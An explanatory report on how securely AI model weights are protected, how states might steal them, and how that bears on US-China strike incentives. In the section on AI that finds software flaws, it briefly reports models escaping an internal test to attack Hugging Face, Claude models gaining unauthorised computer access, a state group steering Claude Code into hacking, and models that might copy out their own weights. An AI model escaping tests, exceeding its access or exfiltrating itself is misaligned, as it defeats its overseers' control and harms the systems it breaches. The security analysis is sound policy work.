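# Stealable AI model weights and the incentive to strike first between AI powers

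## What model weights are and why their theft raises a question of war

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to produce its output. Anyone with the weights, the model's design and enough suitable computer chips can run the model. Developers keep weights in computer files, which an intruder can copy like any others.

Many security analysts think a capable state could steal the weights of a leading American model. Governments increasingly treat AI as a source of military and economic power, so such a theft would be more than a commercial matter. The United States and China each fear that the other will pull ahead. The possibility of theft could make either country more or less likely to sabotage or attack the other's data centers.

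### Training a model and running it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, converts text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training software compares each prediction with the text that came next and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of words.

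Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, a stage they call post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on experts from more than 30 countries, found that recent gains come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer. Post-training also changes the weights, so a thief who steals the finished file gets the results of both training stages but still has to supply the computing power for answering questions.

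Running a model does not change its weights. The chips only carry out multiplications using them, so a single answer costs very little, while the largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly all of that money goes into finding the right weights, and once a developer has them, making another copy costs almost nothing.

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (used here to mean weights), according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, a common storage format, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. That fits on one hard drive, and an internet connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in a little over six hours. Running a single copy requires enough chips to hold the whole file in memory, which means at least 35 of Nvidia's H100s at 80 gigabytes each.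 Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), by contrast, takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Moonshot released its K3 model on July 16, 2026 and later that month posted the weights for anyone to access, as Michael Froman recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Developers call such models open-weight. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, which means customers send in questions and get answers back while the weights stay on the company's machines. The weights' safety depends on the company's defences, which the research organisation RAND grades from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the most capable states. If a copy gets out, nobody can reliably recall it.

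### How far ahead the United States is

For questions of war, the AI powers are chiefly the United States and China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. So a Chinese intelligence service that wants the best weights has very few companies to target. American spies have less to steal, since China's strongest developers have tended to publish their weights. For now, weight theft is mostly something China might do to the United States.

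Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from "weeks" to nine months or more, partly because people measure different things. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Those data stop at about the end of 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That figure is an imperfect but fair proxy for China's lag, because K3 was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model when it came out.

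More recent estimates of the American lead are larger. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, puts it at six to nine months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said it could reach nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter, expects the lead to grow from between three and six months to nine. Parekh writes that in November Washington and the American companies moved to block three things Chinese companies had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented just outside China, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Parekh's estimate is more a forecast than a measurement, and it may underestimate how well Chinese engineers adapt.

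Other measures suggest the opposite. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The same month, the South Korean news report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) described a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model.

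A gap of a few points can also be a gap of several months. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for 2026 corresponds to an average of eight points on its index. That is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5, though it looks small beside the index's record of 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

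Averages also hide differences between skills, and the skill that matters most here is hacking, since a state could use it for both theft and sabotage. In July 2026 the American and British governments tested K3 and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how often models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. That large gap may not have lasted. By October a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis's own cybersecurity test, according to 박. The two tests are different, so it's hard to say how much of the change is real progress.

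Six to nine months seems the most reasonable figure for late 2026. It covers only models outsiders can test, and a company's best weights may belong to a model it hasn't released.

The gap in computing capacity is much wider and less disputed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That fits the estimate in Freedom Frequency that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity.

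The most detailed study of a single Chinese site is Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026). It examines a large campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye bought satellite photographs and measured the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the machines inside could draw. They used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips fill the buildings, and estimated that there are about 105,000 of its newer Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

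In computing power, that equals about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Yet it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or roughly an eighth at the top of the range.

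Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its data center directory, puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion so far and projects a total of $13.3 billion and 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Cottier and Bye still expect the site to be far behind Colossus 2 until at least then.

China's computing power is limited by its supply of chips. The country has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States, so it can power far more data centers than it can fill with chips. American export controls keep the best foreign chips out, and Huawei can't make up the difference. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. A successful theft of model weights could therefore eliminate China's lag in models overnight, but China would still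 be just as far behind in chips.

### Theft, sabotage and strikes

A state that wants to close such a gap by hostile means can improve its own capabilities or hold its rival back. Stealing weights does the first, because the thief gets a copy of the model while the owner's copy keeps working as before. The owner loses exclusivity, which may be worth a great deal, but keeps all its capabilities, and it may not notice the theft for months.

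Sabotage damages or slows the rival's project, usually through hacking or insiders. A saboteur might corrupt the data for a training run, introduce faults that make the run fail, or disable the cooling. A strike is a physical attack on a data center or the power plants that supply it. Both leave the owner with less than it had or delay its project. A strike also destroys property in another country and probably kills people, and it is very hard to deny responsibility for.

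Suppose the leading state is nine months ahead. If the trailing state steals the leader's best weights, both have the same model that day, and the leader can continue from there. If the trailing state instead sets the leader's work back by nine months, both end up where the trailing state already was. The attacker gains time but no new ability, so the attack is worthwhile only if it uses that time well.

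The ease of copying weights also limits what an attack can destroy. An owner can keep copies in several places, so a missile that hits a data center destroys chips and interrupts its work, but finished models will usually survive elsewhere. Sabotage and strikes make more sense against a model still in training, or against the capacity to run models at scale.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, brought this kind of attack into the mainstream of AI policy. They argue that states will threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects with measures ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and that such threats could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

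### Preemptive and preventive attack

People who write about these scenarios often speak of a "preemptive" strike, but strategists use that word only for an attack that a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to attack. They call an attack "preventive" if it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

The usual example of preemption is the Six-Day War. In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On June 5 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians still argue over whether Egypt was going to attack, but the reasoning behind the strike was preemptive because it assumed that war would come within days and that whoever moved first would do better.

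Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of prevention from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. American officials feared what China might do years later, not an imminent nuclear attack, since China had no bomb yet. They held back, and China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964.

Most of the AI debate is about prevention, because rivals worry about what a finished model might make possible, not about an imminent attack from the data center training it. The most extreme worry is a decisive advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist the state that holds it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the mere pursuit of such a breakthrough might tempt rivals to act "before their window closes", and they call such action "preventive". Anthropic, one of the three American frontier companies, also describes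 the stakes in national terms. In the darker of its two published scenarios for 2028, authoritarian governments set the rules for AI.

Preemptive and preventive attacks rest on different evidence. A leader considering preemption needs to know what the enemy will do this week, and troop movements or fuelled missiles can help show that. Prevention requires a forecast of how strong a rival will be in some years' time, what it will do with that strength, and whether anything short of force would change the outcome. Forecasts about AI have been poor, which ought to make leaders cautious but could also frighten them into assuming the worst.

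Preventive motives can still lead to preemption. If the trailing state seems ready to bomb the leader's data centers for preventive reasons, the leader has a preemptive reason to hit the bombers first, and the trailing state may expect this. Whether that spiral starts depends on crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even in a tense moment. Missile submarines are the standard example of a stabilizing weapon, because an enemy that can't find them can't escape retaliation by striking first. Data centers are large, fixed and, as the Horinger study shows, visible from orbit. If a state came to depend on them for its defence, they would be a tempting first target.

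### Two opposed hypotheses

One hypothesis is that stealable weights give states an incentive to attack. A leading state that can't keep its models secret can't count on keeping its lead, however much it spends. It might then seek an advantage that is harder to copy, most obviously by destroying the chips on which a rival would run the stolen model. Because theft can go unnoticed, the leader may even attack on the suspicion that its rival already has the weights.

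The other hypothesis is that stealable weights give the trailing state a safer way to catch up. That state might bomb a data center because it fears facing a rival with overwhelming AI while having no equivalent of its own. If it can copy the rival's model, it has much less to fear. Theft is quiet, kills nobody, and gives the thief a working model, whereas a strike only delays the rival and risks war with a nuclear power. Securing the weights might therefore remove the trailing state's least dangerous option and leave it with only more dangerous ones.

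The two hypotheses disagree about the overall danger, but both mechanisms could operate at once because they mostly concern different states. Theft might calm the trailing state while alarming the leader. Which effect is larger depends on how easily a state can get the weights, how useful they are to a country short of chips, and whether anyone in power believes that a lead of six or nine months could become decisive.

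## How easily a state could steal frontier weights

A state that made the weights of a leading American model one of its top intelligence priorities could probably steal them today. Nobody can prove this from public evidence, because only the intelligence services know what they have tried. The judgment rests mostly on what security experts believe states can do and what developers admit about their own defences.

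### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The levels SL1 to SL5 come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts and the public record of past attacks. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and six were government specialists in information security. The researchers listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

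The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to work for each of five classes of attacker. RAND asked them to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences, so the scores reflect what attackers can do more than how exposed any particular AI company is.

Fifteen of the 38 methods are ordinary hacking: exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, defeating the system that controls access, or finding a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the weights. Five are specific to AI, including distillation. Three reach isolated networks or pick up data from cables and electronic emissions, and another three work through suppliers. The remaining twelve involve buildings or people, ranging from bribing an employee to an armed break-in.

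Weights can be stolen in different ways, so a company with excellent software security can still lose them through a dishonest technician. RAND therefore defined each security level by the attackers it should stop, then listed the protections that experts thought a company would need to stop them.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of added protection |
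|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard |
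| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone |

The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ partly in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that calls for SL5. A company at SL4 would be fairly safe from China as long as China's leaders had more important targets. If they came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power, frontier weights would probably be among their top targets.

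RAND's experts agreed closely about what amateurs and criminals could steal, but much less about what states could. Some thought the SL3 protections would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's scale of security levels is therefore least certain for state attackers, who matter most for relations between the United States and China.

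RAND gives several reasons to think experts underestimate states. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the great majority of the most ambitious state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse their tools. A newly discovered software flaw might cost half a million dollars on the open market, but an agency that already has one can use it again for very little. The agencies are also large. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

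A thief's main natural obstacle is the size of the file. Nobody can memorise several terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and moving them over a network is harder to hide than moving a document, as the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. Developers can make this obstacle much larger by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights of Moonshot's K3 could leave at only one megabit per second, copying them would take more than eight months instead of about six hours, and the developer would probably have a better model by then.

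RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate users. The limits are difficult partly because a popular model outputs a lot of text in normal use, and researchers need to move weights between machines.

### How well American developers protect their weights

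On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, the security level meant to stop criminals and insiders, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told it that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

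Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an outsider can't see most of what a security team does. But Anthropic conceded the main point in its own August 2026 risk report. According to Faisal, the company wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or more so, and it had released Opus 4 more than a year earlier. It classed sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) as out of scope for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard.

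*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a policy essay, also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. These judgments aren't fully independent, because the people who make them rely on the same scale and often the same contacts. Still, a company has little reason to understate its own security, so Anthropic's admission is the strongest evidence of the three.

Anthropic has also been the most explicit about which attackers it is trying to stop. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a stricter standard, ASL-3, to protect the weights against non-state attackers. That same month it narrowed the range of insiders the standard covered. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but recruiting an employee is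 one of the most likely ways for a foreign intelligence service to steal weights.

Other developers promised less. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended roughly SL4 security for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement, and roughly SL3 for slightly less capable models, but it included no plan detailed enough for outsiders to check. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed security practices for its more capable models but did not commit the company to a RAND level.

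Frontier AI companies started with little security. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team recalls that the team had two people in 2022, both part-time. The companies have since invested heavily in security, but their models have also become much more attractive to steal.

Official guidance is also new. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, first appeared as a public draft in July 2026. At a NIST workshop that month, speakers were still presenting proposed standards for SL3 and SL5. RAND's 2024 levels remain the common vocabulary, but there is no official test of whether a company meets one.

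### What SL5 would require

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible. It aims for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

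Under the draft, developers would train and study their best models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay in even more restricted areas, each inside a single building. Staff could enter only through interlocking doors and could not bring in wireless devices. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. Physical limits on outgoing data would stop anyone from removing the weights even if every other defence failed.

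These rules would slow researchers down. They could no longer write and run code interactively beside the weights, because every program would need to be tested and digitally signed before it ran. People would have to carry large amounts of data between the restricted areas on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

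Staff would face background interviews and close monitoring, and many would lose access they now have. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some said the weights would never be secure until at most a few dozen people could reach them, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. A company that moves to SL5 while its competitors don't could lose its lead in a few months. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen also expects better security to slow development.

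Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet, including parts of confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside its protected circuits. In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the most promising next step and thought it feasible soon. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that chipmakers don't promise their chips will withstand physical attacks. Designing new security features into a chip takes years, so 2028 is an ambitious target.

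The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Another open problem is how to detect outside data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. Training needs enormous amounts of outside data, so a developer can't keep it all out.

Models that have finished training look easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could build SL5 facilities for running them today, with proven technology. Data would pass through one-way hardware links, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, software that rarely changes and very restricted access. RAND recommends these sites for national security and emergency work.

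A sealed site like this protects the weights only if every other copy is at least as secure. A company that serves the same model to the public has to keep copies in ordinary data centers with internet connections. It also had a copy wherever it trained the model. SL5 might therefore be practical first for a model that a company or government keeps for internal use, such as one that does AI research. That would still cover some of the most valuable weights.

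Paying for security is another problem. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. They call for public investment in protections that a company can't justify commercially, and for the government to share classified intelligence about threats. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from these recommendations. The economic argument for public investment is still sound. If China stole a model, much of the harm would fall on people other than the company's shareholders, so the company will tend to spend too little on preventing theft.

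### The record of known and suspected theft

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have emerged since. The December 2026 reports about OpenAI and Anthropic describe weak protection but don't allege that anyone has taken a model.

Model weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. Both cases involved people who had received the files legitimately, so they are weak evidence about whether a spy could break into a closed system.

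Intruders have also taken other secrets from the same kinds of companies. In the Operation Aurora attacks, which Google disclosed in 2010 and traced to China, hackers stole trade secrets from Google and other American firms. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers over nearly a year. None of these incidents involved model weights, but the Ding case suggests that an insider can copy files for months without being noticed.

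Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely" targeting American AI developers. Given China's past behaviour, it would be surprising if they weren't, but this doesn't show whether they have succeeded.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. The owner's copy still works after a theft, so nothing appears to be missing. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A company that did discover a theft might keep quiet to protect its share price, and its government might ask it to keep quiet to avoid revealing how the theft was discovered.

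The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen frontier weights. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of such a theft at 30 percent and thinks the public would hear about only one in five. After hearing of none, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 26 percent. The starting numbers are invented, but the result is similar for any kind of theft that usually stays secret.

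The behaviour of Chinese companies is somewhat better evidence. They still trail American developers by months, and Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that American agencies accuse them of systematically distilling American models. A company that had the weights of the best American model would have less need to distil them. This makes it less likely that Chinese companies have free use of stolen weights, though an intelligence service could still have a copy that it has kept to itself.

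### AI that finds software flaws

AI models can now find and exploit software flaws well enough to matter to both thieves and defenders. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) reported that the group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into trying to break into about 30 targets, including large technology companies. Claude Code did much of the hacking itself.

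By the summer of 2026, models were breaking into real systems without anyone asking them to. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible and had escaped from an internal test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers after a misconfigured test environment let them onto the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a state running its own model would do the same.

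None of these attacks took closed weights, and the targets may have been much easier to breach than a frontier developer's most protected servers. But the attacks suggest that work which once needed a skilled team is becoming possible with fewer experts. Each of RAND's classes of attacker has a certain number of experts working for a certain time. If ten people with good models can do what used to take 100, an SL3 system may no longer keep out the criminals it was designed to stop.

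Governments and companies on both sides see the danger. In an August open letter, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). Some of the signers sell security products, so the urgency may be partly commercial. In September, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

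Defenders benefit from the same models. A developer can use its best model to look for flaws in its own source code, which outside attackers usually can't see, before anyone else has access to that model. As long as American models stay as far ahead at hacking as they were in July's government tests of K3, American companies can find many of their own weaknesses first. DeepSeek's strong showing in October suggests that this lead may not last long.

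Defenders can also catch AI-driven attacks, as Hugging Face did. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign partly because the hackers were using its product, which let it see what they were doing. If a Chinese agency switched to a Chinese model on its own chips, it would lose some skill, but Anthropic could no longer see what it was doing.

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the fix is installed. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. AI can speed up the discovery of flaws much more easily than it can make thousands of employees and suppliers install updates, and an attacker needs only one way in that nobody has closed.

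AI agents are also a new kind of insider. Developers give them access to code and internal systems, and an outsider who manipulated one could use that access. Thiergart and colleagues also consider models that might try to copy their own weights out of the company. They treat both as insider threats, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

Encryption may offer less protection than it used to. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, warned that AI companies had made mathematical discoveries that could weaken some existing encryption methods. American authorities said that this was not an immediate or widespread threat, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). A spy agency could record encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. This works well for diplomatic cables but less well for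 weights, which go out of date quickly. A method that could decrypt the data within months would be more dangerous, because developers rely on encryption whenever they move weights between sites.

For the next year or two, these changes probably help thieves more than defenders, because the developers' systems are large, change constantly and contain a lot of old software, while the strongest protections are years away. After that the balance could shift toward defenders, especially if developers use AI to rebuild the small amount of software that touches the weights and prove that it works correctly. Physical measures such as isolated networks and slow outgoing connections hold up better against AI, because a model that finds a software flaw still can't send data over a connection that doesn't exist. AI is also less useful for bribing technicians than for finding software flaws.

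The companies seem to take the problem seriously. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's report of the same name, found that hacking ability had led to more changes in the company's report than anything else had. Those changes included revisions to the appendix on weight security. Yet Anthropic's safety policy has no formal threshold for hacking ability.

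### How well Chinese developers protect their weights

Much less is known about security at Chinese companies. No public assessment seems to rate Moonshot, DeepSeek or Huawei on RAND's scale, and none of the three has described its defences in nearly as much detail as Anthropic has.

In the best-known incident, in January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database of chat histories and secret keys open to the internet without a password. The lapse was serious, but it involved customer data and happened when DeepSeek was growing extremely fast. It is therefore weak evidence that the company's weights are as exposed today, or that its competitors are equally careless.

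Where Chinese companies run their models may matter more. Some have rented Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, where American agencies and their allies have more ways to get in. Inside China, the state can help protect companies it considers important, though a private developer can do little to keep its weights from its own government.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced open-weight releases. So the main targets for American spies are models that Chinese companies haven't released yet and any that they build for the military. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, American agencies would have a much stronger reason to steal them.

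## What a stolen model would give the thief

A frontier model's weights are useful to a thief only if the thief can run them, which takes chips, software that splits the model across the chips, and engineers who understand both. The thief also has little time to benefit from the model, because its owner is already working on a better one.

### Running the copy

China could probably provide the software and staff to run a stolen model. Moonshot and DeepSeek already run very large models. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal a model's architecture, or how its parts fit together. American companies write their software mainly for chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a thief with Huawei chips would have to rewrite much of it, which might take a few weeks or a few months.

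A country with no AI industry of its own would find this much harder. It would also gain less, because it can already download a Chinese model that is only months behind the frontier.

Chips are the tighter limit. Suppose China steals a model as large as Moonshot's K3 and runs it on a tenth of Huawei's Horinger data center. K3 is a stand-in here because American developers don't publish the sizes of their best models.

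| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | Published for K3, assumed for the stolen model |
| File size | 2.8 terabytes | Calculated from an assumed one byte per parameter |
| Chips per running copy | 64 H100-equivalents | Assumed: about 35 to hold the file, the rest for work in progress |
| Tasks each copy handles at once | 200 | Assumed |
| Chips set aside | 8,100 H100-equivalents | A tenth of Cottier and Bye's published estimate for Horinger |
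| Running copies | About 127 | Calculated |
| Tasks at once | About 25,000 | Calculated |

An intelligence service could do a lot with 25,000 AI agents working day and night, but they would be far too few to serve the Chinese public. The published uncertainty about Horinger's size alone gives a range of about 11,000 to 44,000 agents, and the assumed figures are even less certain. On the same assumptions, SpaceX's Colossus 2 could handle about 3.6 million tasks at once. That is at least consistent with a 2024 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model can later run "millions" of copies of it.

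In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites Amodei's figure and explains that it would be lower if models used more computing power on each answer, which often improves their results. If the hardest problems take 100 times as much, China's 25,000 tasks become 250. The thief also has to keep paying for that computing power, and Ord points out that at the scale of a leading company it would cost far more than the training the thief avoided.

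Ord concluded that such a shift would make weights less worth securing, but he assumed that developers would stop scaling up training. Post-training has grown, so a stolen file is probably worth more than Ord's scenario implies.

China could add chips from elsewhere. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Chinese companies also use data centers in Southeast Asia, but it would be risky to keep a stolen model there because foreign staff or an American agency might find the file.

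### How long a copy stays valuable

A stolen copy may be the best model in the world for only a few months, until the owner finishes its successor, but it can remain the best model in China for longer. If Chinese developers trail by six to nine months, they would need about that long to match a newly released American model on their own. Assuming it takes one to three months to get the copy working, it would then outperform anything China has built itself for three to eight months. Stealing the model before its release would add however long the owner keeps it in-house.

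Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much time a thief could gain. Anthropic held it back from general release in the spring of 2026 because it was so good at hacking. By September, an American developer had found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China cited this comparison and put the gap at five months. A thief who took Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it would therefore have gained about five months in this one skill, minus the time needed to get the model running.

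Five months could be enough time for hacking. An agency could use the model to find unknown software flaws, break into networks and leave hidden ways back in, and some of that access would last after the model had lost its lead. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that American AI companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered vulnerabilities. A list of those flaws would be tiny compared with several terabytes of weights, and a spy could use it without running a model.

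The money a thief saves also shrinks quickly. Ord cites Epoch AI's finding that better algorithms and chips cut the cost of training a model to a given standard by about three quarters each year. If a model cost $400 million to train, a rival could match it for about $200 million six months later and $100 million after a year.

The weights also don't show how to build the next model. Banerjee thinks a thief would learn little about the owner's research from them unless the company had trained the model on its internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about that research. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) rates the protection of weights separately from the protection of algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training work. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from Situational Awareness written when GPT-4 was current, dismissed the theft of GPT-4's weights as unimportant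 but treated the developers' new methods as vital.

Even a thief who has the written methods may lack the experience to use them. Lohn compares the problem to building the machines that print the most advanced chips, which is hard even with stolen designs because engineers have spent decades learning to keep the machines running. AI companies are making that kind of experience easier to steal, since they increasingly record their work in a form that AI agents can use. Banerjee expects an intruder who reaches the weights to have taken many of the algorithmic secrets as well. The weights and secrets together would be worth far more than the weights alone, and would stay useful for much longer.

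### Open and secret use

Neither selling access to a stolen model nor publishing its weights looks attractive for a state. Banerjee argues that a thief with fewer chips than the owner couldn't match the owner's prices, and that the owner could respond by releasing a better model.

The owner could probably recognise its model, too. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious product. The thief could retrain the model to remove such markers but couldn't be sure of finding them all. Once the owner had proof, it would look for the breach and close it, and Washington would have grounds for sanctions.

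A copy that runs only inside a military or intelligence network carries much less of this risk, because outsiders can't send it queries. The thief could also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers to deploy models safely.

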